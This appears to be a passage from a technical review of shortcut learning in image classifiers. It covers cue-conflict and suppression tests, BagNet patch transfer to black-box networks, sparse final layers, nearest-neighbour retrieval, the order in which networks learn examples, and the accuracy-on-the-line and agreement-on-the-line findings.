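BagNet's success is often linked to the claim that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than on shape. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues made that claim in 2019 after testing networks on images whose shape and texture conflicted. Burgert and colleagues object that the texture in these images also included colour and pieces of outline, and that it filled the background as well as the object. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

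Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one kind of cue at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. They used 50 pictures from each of 16 categories. They disrupted shape by cutting the pictures into tiles and shuffling them, and weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges.

| | 3 by 3 tiles shuffled | 6 by 6 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
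|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP transformer, trained with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |

The ordinary ResNet-50 suffered most from fine shuffling, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that it depends mainly on local shape. Training mattered a great deal, since the same design kept 62% of its accuracy when trained with a modern procedure. They note that such procedures can include alterations similar to those in the test, which may explain part of the improvement.

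However, the treatments were not equally strong. In a check on 800 ImageNet pictures, fine shuffling left about 18% of the shape measure, while a smoothing filter nearly identical to the original left about 52% of the texture measure. Some of the difference between 28% and 80% may therefore arise because shuffling removed more shape than smoothing removed texture. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between tiles.

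The results fit Brendel and Bethge's account better than the dispute over texture suggests. With a 3 by 3 grid of tiles, the ordinary ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy even though the object's overall shape was gone. In a 6 by 6 grid, each tile is about 37 pixels across, barely larger than BagNet's largest patch. Only 2 to 3% of 33-pixel patches then lie inside a single tile, compared with about 44% in the 3 by 3 grid. Most of a BagNet's patches would therefore be damaged, and its accuracy could also collapse. BagNet's strongest patches showed beaks, fingers and eyes, which Burgert and colleagues would probably count as local shape.

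Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, find further faults in the conflict images and how they are scored. People often disagreed about which texture an image contained. The usual score is the number of correct shape answers divided by the number of correct shape and texture answers, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose among all their classes instead of a short list, average accuracy on the conflict images was only 4% for shape and 21% for texture, so the score described a small minority of the answers.

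Kim and colleagues also criticise the suppression test for not fully accounting for low-level texture. Their alternative uses 6,000 pictures that each isolate one cue. Ten of the classes are ones people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks, and ten are ones they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. Convolutional networks averaged 46% on the shape pictures and 63% on the texture pictures. This shows that they can use both cues, but the gap may come from the choice of classes, since the two halves use different ones. The test also can't show which cue a network uses for an ordinary photograph of a clock.

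The cues a network relies on also vary with its training data. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on medical images, removing colour usually hurt performance more than it did for everyday photographs, and networks trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. Results from ImageNet may therefore be a poor guide to the cues a network uses on tissue slides.

### Trying BagNet's patches on another network

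Researchers can use a BagNet to find a cue to test on a network whose internals they can't access. Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues (2021) did this in *Patch Shortcuts*, using A2D2, a dataset of street scenes recorded for self-driving research. They trained a BagNet with 17-pixel patches and a ResNet-50 to decide whether a scene contained a car. The BagNet was 97.0% accurate and the ResNet-50 97.5%. They treated the ResNet-50 as a black box, with access only to its answers.

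The method has three steps:

1. Find the patches in the top 1% of BagNet's evidence for "car".
2. Keep only those that contain no part of a car, according to labels that the collection provides for every pixel. These included bits of kerb, rubbish bins and buildings.
3. Copy each patch to 198 positions in its own picture, one at a time, and check whether the black box now answers "car".

The black box wrongly predicted "car" for 10% of the original car-free scenes and 20% of the altered ones. For the BagNet, the rate rose from 37% to 65%. The patches therefore affected a network that was not used to choose them, though less than they affected the BagNet.

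Pasting anything into a picture can cause errors, so Rosenzweig and colleagues also tried ordinary car-free patches. On average, a patch chosen with the BagNet changed the black box's prediction to "car" at 20.6 of the 198 positions, compared with 11.9 for an ordinary patch. Scrambling the pixels of the chosen patches, or replacing them with their average colour, reduced the number to between 5 and 8. Over half of the effect could come from pasting in any piece of street scene, but choosing patches with the BagNet increased it.

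This intervention shows that adding an extra copy of a patch can change the black box's answer. It does not show that the black box used the patch in its original position. Masking the original patches in scenes with cars would test that. The experiment also does not explain why a kerb counts as evidence for a car. The kerb may be a shortcut, since cars often park beside kerbs, or a piece of kerb may look like part of a car at this low resolution.

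The black box's reaction to a patch also depended on the patch's position. It was strongest in the lower part of the picture, especially on the side of oncoming traffic, and very weak above street level. A BagNet can't learn a rule such as "this shape counts only on the road", so this method will miss shortcuts that depend on position. It will also miss cues larger than a patch.

### Sparse linear layers

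A final layer is easier to read if each class depends on only a few features. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept a trained network's features and fitted a new final layer with a penalty on its weights β:

penalty = λ[(1 − α)·½Σβ² + αΣ|β|].

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α sets the balance between its two terms. The squared term adds almost nothing to the penalty when a weight is close to zero. The absolute-value term adds the same amount per unit of weight, however small the weight is, so a feature gets a weight of exactly zero unless it reduces the prediction error by more than that amount.

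With this penalty, an ImageNet classifier needed only 20 to 30 of the 2,048 features per class, and its accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2%. On Places-10, a collection of scenes in ten classes, accuracy fell more, from 83.3% to 77.4%.

Reading only the largest weights of the original layer would not have been a good substitute for the sparse layer. When Wong and colleagues kept only the ten largest weights per class, the original ImageNet layer was 58.5% accurate and the sparse layer 69.8%. When they removed those ten and kept the rest, the original was still 55.2% accurate, while the sparse layer fell to 10.8%. A short list of features therefore describes most of what the sparse layer does but leaves out much of what the original does.

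They also tested whether people could predict the sparse classifier's behaviour. Annotators saw five of a class's features, with their weights and pictures showing what activates each feature, but not the class's name. They then chose which of three photographs the classifier would score highest for that class. They were right 63.0% of the time for the sparse layer and 35.6% for the original layer, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing.

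For more than 30% of the sparse classifier's errors on ImageNet, setting a single feature to zero corrected the answer. Wong and colleagues showed annotators such images without labels, together with illustrations of the top feature for the wrong class and the top feature for the right class. The annotators said the wrong class's feature matched the image 70.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% when a randomly chosen feature replaced it. In one case the feature responded to red tips, and the researchers suggest addressing this by adding training pictures of maracas without red tips.

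If the tested images are typical, at least a fifth of the classifier's errors (0.3 × 0.707) can be attributed to one feature with a pattern people can recognise in the image. That pattern is not necessarily a shortcut. When two classes have nearly equal scores, removing any sizeable contribution to the wrong class will correct the answer, even if the feature describes a real similarity between the objects.

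The features themselves are still hard to interpret. Wong and colleagues had to interpret each one through generated pictures or highlighted regions, and they note that generated pictures for standard networks are often hard to read. Their main examples therefore come from networks trained to resist small adversarial changes to the input, which tend to have more recognisable features. A person may also give a feature a convincing name that covers only part of what activates it.

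The sparse classifier is also a different model from the original, so its cues need testing on the original. Wong and colleagues edited photographs to add patterns that annotators had identified as spurious, such as a chain-link fence for "ballplayer" and water for "snorkel". The edits consistently changed the sparse classifier's answer but only sometimes changed the original's. They give figures for this transfer in a language experiment, where the sparse layer had shown that a model treated religious words as evidence that a comment was not abusive. Adding "christianity" to abusive comments made the sparse model call 74.4% of them harmless and the standard model 62.2%.

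### Nearest neighbours on learned features

Nearest-neighbour search on raw pixels fails when objects shift slightly. A common alternative is to compute a network's features for every picture and find the pictures whose features are most similar. Researchers can then examine what these neighbours have in common.

In *CytoNet*, Schiffer, Boztoprak and colleagues (2025) used this method on microscope images of human brain tissue, each covering a square about 4 mm wide. They wanted features that distinguish areas of the cerebral cortex, which differ in how their cells are arranged. One of the networks they tested was trained with SimCLR, which needs no labels. SimCLR makes two randomly altered copies of each image and trains the network to give the two copies similar features and other images different ones.

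Schiffer and colleagues picked four images at random and retrieved the three nearest neighbours of each. The neighbours resembled the original in general tissue shape and blood vessel pattern, but they often came from a different brain area. They describe this as shortcut learning and give a plausible reason. Blood vessels and folds survive the random alterations, so a network can use them to match two altered copies of an image without learning how the cells are arranged.

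Twelve neighbours are very few, and because the atlas has more than a hundred areas, even fairly good features would sometimes retrieve a neighbour from the wrong one. A stronger test would count how often neighbours share an area across thousands of pictures and compare the result with random pairs. Classification scores support their interpretation, though. On brains used in training, a linear classifier on the SimCLR features of a ResNet-50 reached an average F1 score of 0.25 (1 is perfect) over 113 areas. The score was 0.64 when Schiffer and colleagues instead trained the same network design, on the same number of pictures, to give similar features to tissue from nearby places in the cortex. On brains not used in training, the scores were 0.11 and 0.32.

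Neighbours show which similarities a network's features encode, but its final layer may not use them. Suppose a network has two features, one that is 10 for grass and 0 for sand, and another that is 1 for cows and −1 for camels. A cow on grass is then (10, 1), a cow on sand is (0, 1) and a camel on grass is (10, −1). The squared distance from the cow on grass is 100 to the cow on sand and only 4 to the camel on grass, so the nearest neighbour shares the background. But if the final layer gives the features weights of 0 and 1, the background doesn't affect the classification. Conversely, a shortcut that barely affects the distances can decide the classification if its weight is large.

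There is also a risk in using such a neighbour rule as a reference classifier and comparing its errors with the network's. If z and z′ are the features of two pictures, their scores for a class with weights w can differ by at most

|w·(z − z′)| ≤ |w| × |z − z′|.

Pictures with nearly identical features get nearly identical scores from the final layer, and usually the same label. If cows and camels on grass have similar features, the network and the neighbour rule will tend to make the same mistakes. A high κ between them comes partly from their shared features, so it is not independent evidence that the network relies on any particular cue.

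Raw-pixel neighbours avoid this problem because they don't depend on the network. Brendel and Bethge's BagNets are a middle case, since they learn their own features but usually from the same training pictures as the network under study. A BagNet can learn the same shortcut independently, but its errors need not match the network's. When neighbours are found using learned features, the researcher could use a second network trained on different data, or change the suspected cue in the picture and check whether the first network's prediction changes.

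## Comparisons during training and on new datasets

A network changes during training, so a simple classifier may describe it well at first and badly later. Researchers have compared the two at many points in training, and have also compared how much accuracy each loses on newly collected images.

### How much of a network's success a linear classifier explains

In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues tracked networks from their random starting weights to find out how much of a network's success at each point in training a linear classifier could account for. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual training procedure.

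Their measure uses mutual information, which is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With two equally common classes, someone who hasn't seen the picture is uncertain about its label by exactly 1 bit. If a classifier is right with probability p in both classes, its answer removes

I(F; Y) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of that uncertainty, where F is the classifier's answer and Y is the true label. An accuracy of 50% gives 0 bits, 75% gives 0.19, 90% gives 0.53 and 100% gives 1.

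Now let L be the answer of a linear classifier. I(F; Y | L) is the amount that the network's answer adds for someone who already knows L. The part of the network's success that the linear classifier explains is the rest:

μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L).

If the network adds no information about Y beyond what L provides, then μ equals I(F; Y) and the linear classifier explains all of the network's success. Because μ can't exceed the information about Y in either classifier's answers, a weak linear classifier can explain only a little of an accurate network's success.

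Nakkiran and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on three two-class image tasks and a fully connected network on one two-class task with artificial data. Early in training, μ stayed close to I(F; Y), so almost everything the network had learned about the labels was also available from the linear classifier. The table shows the share explained, μ/I(F; Y), when the network first matched the linear classifier's performance.

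| Task | Accuracy of the best linear classifier | Share explained by the linear classifier | Share explained by a classifier with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 0–4 or 5–9 | 87% | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, animal or object | 75% | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, first five classes or last five | 58% | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Artificial data with a wavy boundary | 80% | 0.74 | 0.27 |

The last column is a control that replaces the linear classifier with an imaginary one that performs equally well but makes its errors at random. The control still explains about half of the network's success on digits, because any two accurate classifiers share a lot of information about the label. The linear classifier explains more than the control in every task, so the networks' early rules resembled linear ones in particular.

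Two classifiers can reach a share of 0.79 with only about half of their errors in common. This happens when each is right on 87% of the digits and their errors are spread evenly over the two classes, and it corresponds to an error consistency (κ) of about 0.43. The phrase "almost entirely", which Nakkiran and colleagues use for the early gains, therefore fits the start of this phase better than its end.

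Many linear classifiers do about equally well on the third task, so the researchers trained one to imitate the answers the network gave at the end of the early phase. The result shows that some linear classifier resembles the network, but nobody could have identified that classifier without training the network first.

### What the finished network retains

After the early phase, the network kept improving, but μ levelled off near I(L; Y), the mutual information between the linear classifier's predictions and the labels, and stayed there even when the network was trained until it fitted every training image. Nakkiran and colleagues conclude that the network retains the simple classifier and adds more complex rules to it.

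"Retains" here means that the network's answers still contain the information about the true label in the linear classifier's answers, not that the network still computes them in the same way. A perfect network would retain every classifier in this sense, because L adds no information about the label once the true label is known. A network that recognised leaf diseases perfectly from their symptoms would therefore retain Noyan's eight-pixel background classifier, even if it ignored the background.

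Accuracy alone can still account for much of the template information that less accurate networks retain, although retention is not guaranteed. For example, if a network is 90% accurate, a template is 60% accurate and their errors are unrelated, μ is about 64% of the template's information.

The linear classifier may also explain very little of the trained network's success. On the third task, an 18-layer ResNet reached over 90% accuracy, which corresponds to more than 0.53 bits of information about the label. The best linear classifier reached 58%, or about 0.02 bits, so it can explain less than 4% of the ResNet's success.

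Nakkiran and colleagues stress that a network need not be linear, even early in training. In one demonstration, a network closely matched a linear classifier on the training distribution but had a very irregular decision boundary elsewhere. An auditor who finds that a network behaves like a linear classifier on images from the training source therefore can't assume it will do so on images from another source.

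They also compared the ResNet with convolutional networks of two, four and six layers trained to imitate its final answers. These explained 0.68, 0.72 and 0.72 of its success at the points where it matched their performance, compared with 0.20, 0.31 and 0.40 for controls with random errors. The curves levelled off one after another, as expected if the ResNet learned simple rules before complex ones, though the phases were less distinct for the deeper convolutional networks.

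### Memorising the exceptions to a simple rule

A theorem in the same paper shows how a classifier can still rely on a simple rule after its training accuracy reaches 100%. Each training example has a cue, +1 or −1, that matches its label with probability 1 − p. It also has one private feature, drawn from so many possibilities that almost no two examples share one. A linear classifier learns to give every training example a score of 1 in favour of its correct label.

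With p = 0.1 and all weights starting at zero, the cue's weight ends up close to 1 − 2p = 0.8. An ordinary example gets 0.8 from the cue and the remaining 0.2 from its private feature. An exception gets −0.8 from the cue, so its private feature must contribute 1.8. The classifier is then right on every training example. A new example almost always has a private feature that wasn't in the training set, so that feature's weight is zero. The prediction then depends only on the cue, and accuracy is 90%.

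Nakkiran and colleagues present this as a case where memorising noise does no harm, because the simple rule also achieves 90%. But if the cue is a shortcut that points to the wrong class in every new picture, the classifier gets practically all of them wrong, even though it learned the correct label of every exception in training. Barsbey and colleagues suspected something similar in deep networks trained with small learning rates.

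### The order in which networks learn pictures

The measure μ describes a whole test set, whereas Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020) scored individual pictures in *Let's Agree to Agree*. They trained many copies of a network from different random weights and recorded, at several points during training, what share of the copies labelled each picture correctly. A picture's accessibility score is the average of this share over those points, so it is high if the copies learn the picture early.

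At most points in training, either nearly all the copies were right on a given picture or nearly all were wrong. If they had learned independently, about half of them would have been right on any given picture halfway through training. Every copy learned to classify the pictures in much the same order.

Networks with different designs also learned images in a similar order. On ImageNet, the correlation in accessibility scores was 0.99 between two groups of ResNet-50 networks, 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, although AlexNet's final error rate was 45% and ResNet-50's was 24%. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn before learning others. All of these are convolutional networks, so the correlations don't show whether vision transformers follow the same order.

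The researchers then turned a small convolutional network into a linear classifier by removing its nonlinear steps, and trained it on five kinds of small mammal. It reached 43% accuracy, compared with 56% for the ordinary version. Both versions learned roughly the same pictures first, which fits the early linear phase that Nakkiran and colleagues found. The linear networks finished learning within a few passes through the data, too quickly for a useful accessibility score, so the researchers compared the two versions by counting the pictures both got right.

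Hacohen and colleagues compared the networks with one method that is not a neural network, AdaBoost. It trains a series of weak classifiers (here, up to 100 linear ones), giving more weight each time to the pictures that earlier ones got wrong, and combines their answers in a weighted vote. AdaBoost learns a picture "early" if it needs only a few weak classifiers to get it right.

On CIFAR-10, the order in which AdaBoost learned images from pixels had a correlation of 0.35 with the order in which the networks learned them. When AdaBoost used features from Inception-V3, a network trained on ImageNet, it became much more accurate, but the correlation fell to 0.05. The networks also learned most of the images that AdaBoost learned from pixels, so the methods differed more in the order they learned images than in which images they eventually got right.

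These results are evidence against the idea that some pictures are easy for every method and are therefore learned first. They are weaker evidence about simple classifiers in general, because AdaBoost concentrates on pictures it has got wrong and learns by adding voters rather than by adjusting one set of weights. A template or nearest-neighbour classifier might follow the networks' order more closely than AdaBoost does, or less closely.

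Networks also seem to need some easily found structure in the data to learn examples in a shared order. They showed no common order when learning to separate two overlapping clouds of random points, or when memorising real photographs with shuffled labels. The structure in the data could be the intended feature or a shortcut, because a reliable coloured border would also make the pictures that contain it easy to learn.

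### Simple and deep classifiers on new test sets

When a network's accuracy drops on images from a new source, an auditor may run a simple classifier on the same images to see whether its accuracy also drops. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) shows why a similar drop is weak evidence that the two models classify images in the same way.

They collected results from more than 3,000 trained models, including nearest-neighbour rules, logistic regression, random forests and many deep networks. They converted each accuracy to its z value on the standard normal curve, as in the earlier calculation with AUCs. Then they plotted each model's accuracy on a test set from the same source as its training data against its accuracy on a test set from a different source.

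On this scale, the models often fell on nearly a straight line. For CIFAR-10.2, a new test set collected by closely following the procedure for CIFAR-10, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models. The simple classifiers lay on the same line as the deep networks. Changing the training set size, the length of training or the network's settings moved a model along the line but not off it.

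A later fit to neural networks on these two collections, which Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, report, is

z(new) = 0.768 × z(old) − 0.287.

It turns accuracies on CIFAR-10 into these predictions:

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Predicted accuracy on CIFAR-10.2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 39% | 11 points |
| 80% | 64% | 16 points |
| 95% | 84% | 11 points |

A crude pixel classifier with 50% accuracy and an excellent network with 95% accuracy would drop by the same number of points, so the network's drop would not suggest that it matches pixels as the crude classifier does. A network with 80% accuracy would drop more than either, but this would not indicate a special weakness, since any model at that accuracy should drop about 16 points.

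### Why different rules can lose the same accuracy

Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, and each picture equals yμ plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel. A linear classifier answers with the sign of w·x. Its accuracy on the z scale is

z = w·μ/(σ|w|).

In the new data, the difference between the classes shrinks to α times its old size and the noise grows to γ times its old size. The classes may also shift in a random direction that has nothing to do with w. Then

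z(new) = (α/γ) × z(old) + a remainder,

where the remainder is small if the pictures have many pixels, because two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. The weights w have dropped out of the slope. Every linear classifier loses accuracy by the same rule, whichever pixels it uses. In simulations, nearest-neighbour classifiers followed the line too, although the proof doesn't cover them.

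The model also shows that an equal drop in accuracy is weak evidence that two classifiers use the same strategy. Suppose one classifier uses only the left half of each image, another uses only the right half, and both are 90% accurate. If α/γ is 0.7, both fall to about 82%. But because the noise in the two halves is independent, the classifiers share only as many errors as chance predicts, so their κ is 0.

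Some images are harder to classify than others, so even dissimilar classifiers share some errors. But measuring a similar drop in accuracy can't replace comparing their errors image by image.

### When models leave the line

The proof assumes that the change in the data is independent of the classifiers. Miller and colleagues note that the line can disappear when someone chooses the change with knowledge of the models. Removing or reversing a suspected shortcut is such a change, because it harms only the classifiers that use the shortcut. In the star-and-moon experiment, the fully connected network failed when positions were random, but the convolutional one did not.

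Camelyon17 is a collection of breast cancer tissue images from several hospitals, and the task is to detect tumour in small patches. Models with about 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored from about 50%, which is guessing, to 95% on another hospital. The hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, so some models plausibly relied on stain colour more than others, though the spread in accuracy alone doesn't establish this. Miller and colleagues also tested whether near-duplicate images could produce such variation, and found that reducing the variety of test images in a CIFAR-10 experiment increased the variation.

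With independent noise added to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 test pictures, the line explained only 44% of the variation between models. It explained 93% when the noise varied across pixels in the same pattern as the pictures themselves. This agrees with an extension of the paper's theoretical model, in which the line holds if the new data scale up the variation in the original data and fails if they change its pattern.

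Models trained on other data can also deviate from the line. Networks trained on ImageNet can label CIFAR-10 pictures without further training, because ImageNet contains the same kinds of object. Their accuracy still fell on CIFAR-10.2, but by less than the line predicts. Miller and colleagues infer that the usual loss comes partly from training on CIFAR-10 and partly from the new pictures being harder for current methods. An auditor who blamed shortcuts for the whole loss would therefore overestimate their effect.

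### Agreement between networks on new pictures

Baek and colleagues repeated this analysis with pairs of models. They measured agreement, the share of pictures to which both models give the same label, right or wrong. Measuring agreement doesn't require knowing the correct labels, so anyone with a batch of new pictures can do it.

For pairs of neural networks, agreement on old and new pictures also fell on a straight line whenever accuracy did. The two lines nearly coincided:

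| New test set | Accuracy line: slope, intercept | Agreement line: slope, intercept |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842, −0.216 | 0.857, −0.205 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768, −0.287 | 0.839, −0.226 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.946, −0.309 | 0.972, −0.274 |
| Later satellite photographs | 0.952, −0.163 | 0.954, −0.121 |

The difference in slope was statistically significant only for CIFAR-10.2. On Camelyon17, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a clear line.

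According to the abstract, this pattern appears to hold only for neural networks. Pairs of nearest-neighbour classifiers, linear classifiers or random forests often produced a straight agreement line too, but its slope and intercept differed from those of the accuracy line. Random-feature models, which apply a simple classifier to the outputs of a fixed, mostly untrained feature extractor, were a partial exception, since their two lines nearly matched on CIFAR-10.2.

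The result supports the view that networks and simple classifiers can lose the same amount of accuracy while their answers change in different ways. But Baek and colleagues paired each simple model only with others of its own family, so their plots don't show how often a network agrees with a nearest-neighbour classifier. Testing whether a network works like a nearest-neighbour rule would require measuring that agreement on both test sets and comparing it with the agreement between two networks of similar accuracy.

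Because the two lines nearly coincide for networks, Baek and colleagues could estimate accuracy from agreement on unlabelled images. Their estimates were off by an average of 1.1 percentage points for CIFAR-10.1, 3.9 for CIFAR-10.2 and 5.5 for Camelyon17.

This method could fail if all the networks learn the same shortcut. For example, if ten copies of the fully connected star-and-moon network all learned position, their agreement on the pictures with random positions would stay near 100% while their accuracy fell to about 50%, and the unlabelled pictures would give no sign of the drop.
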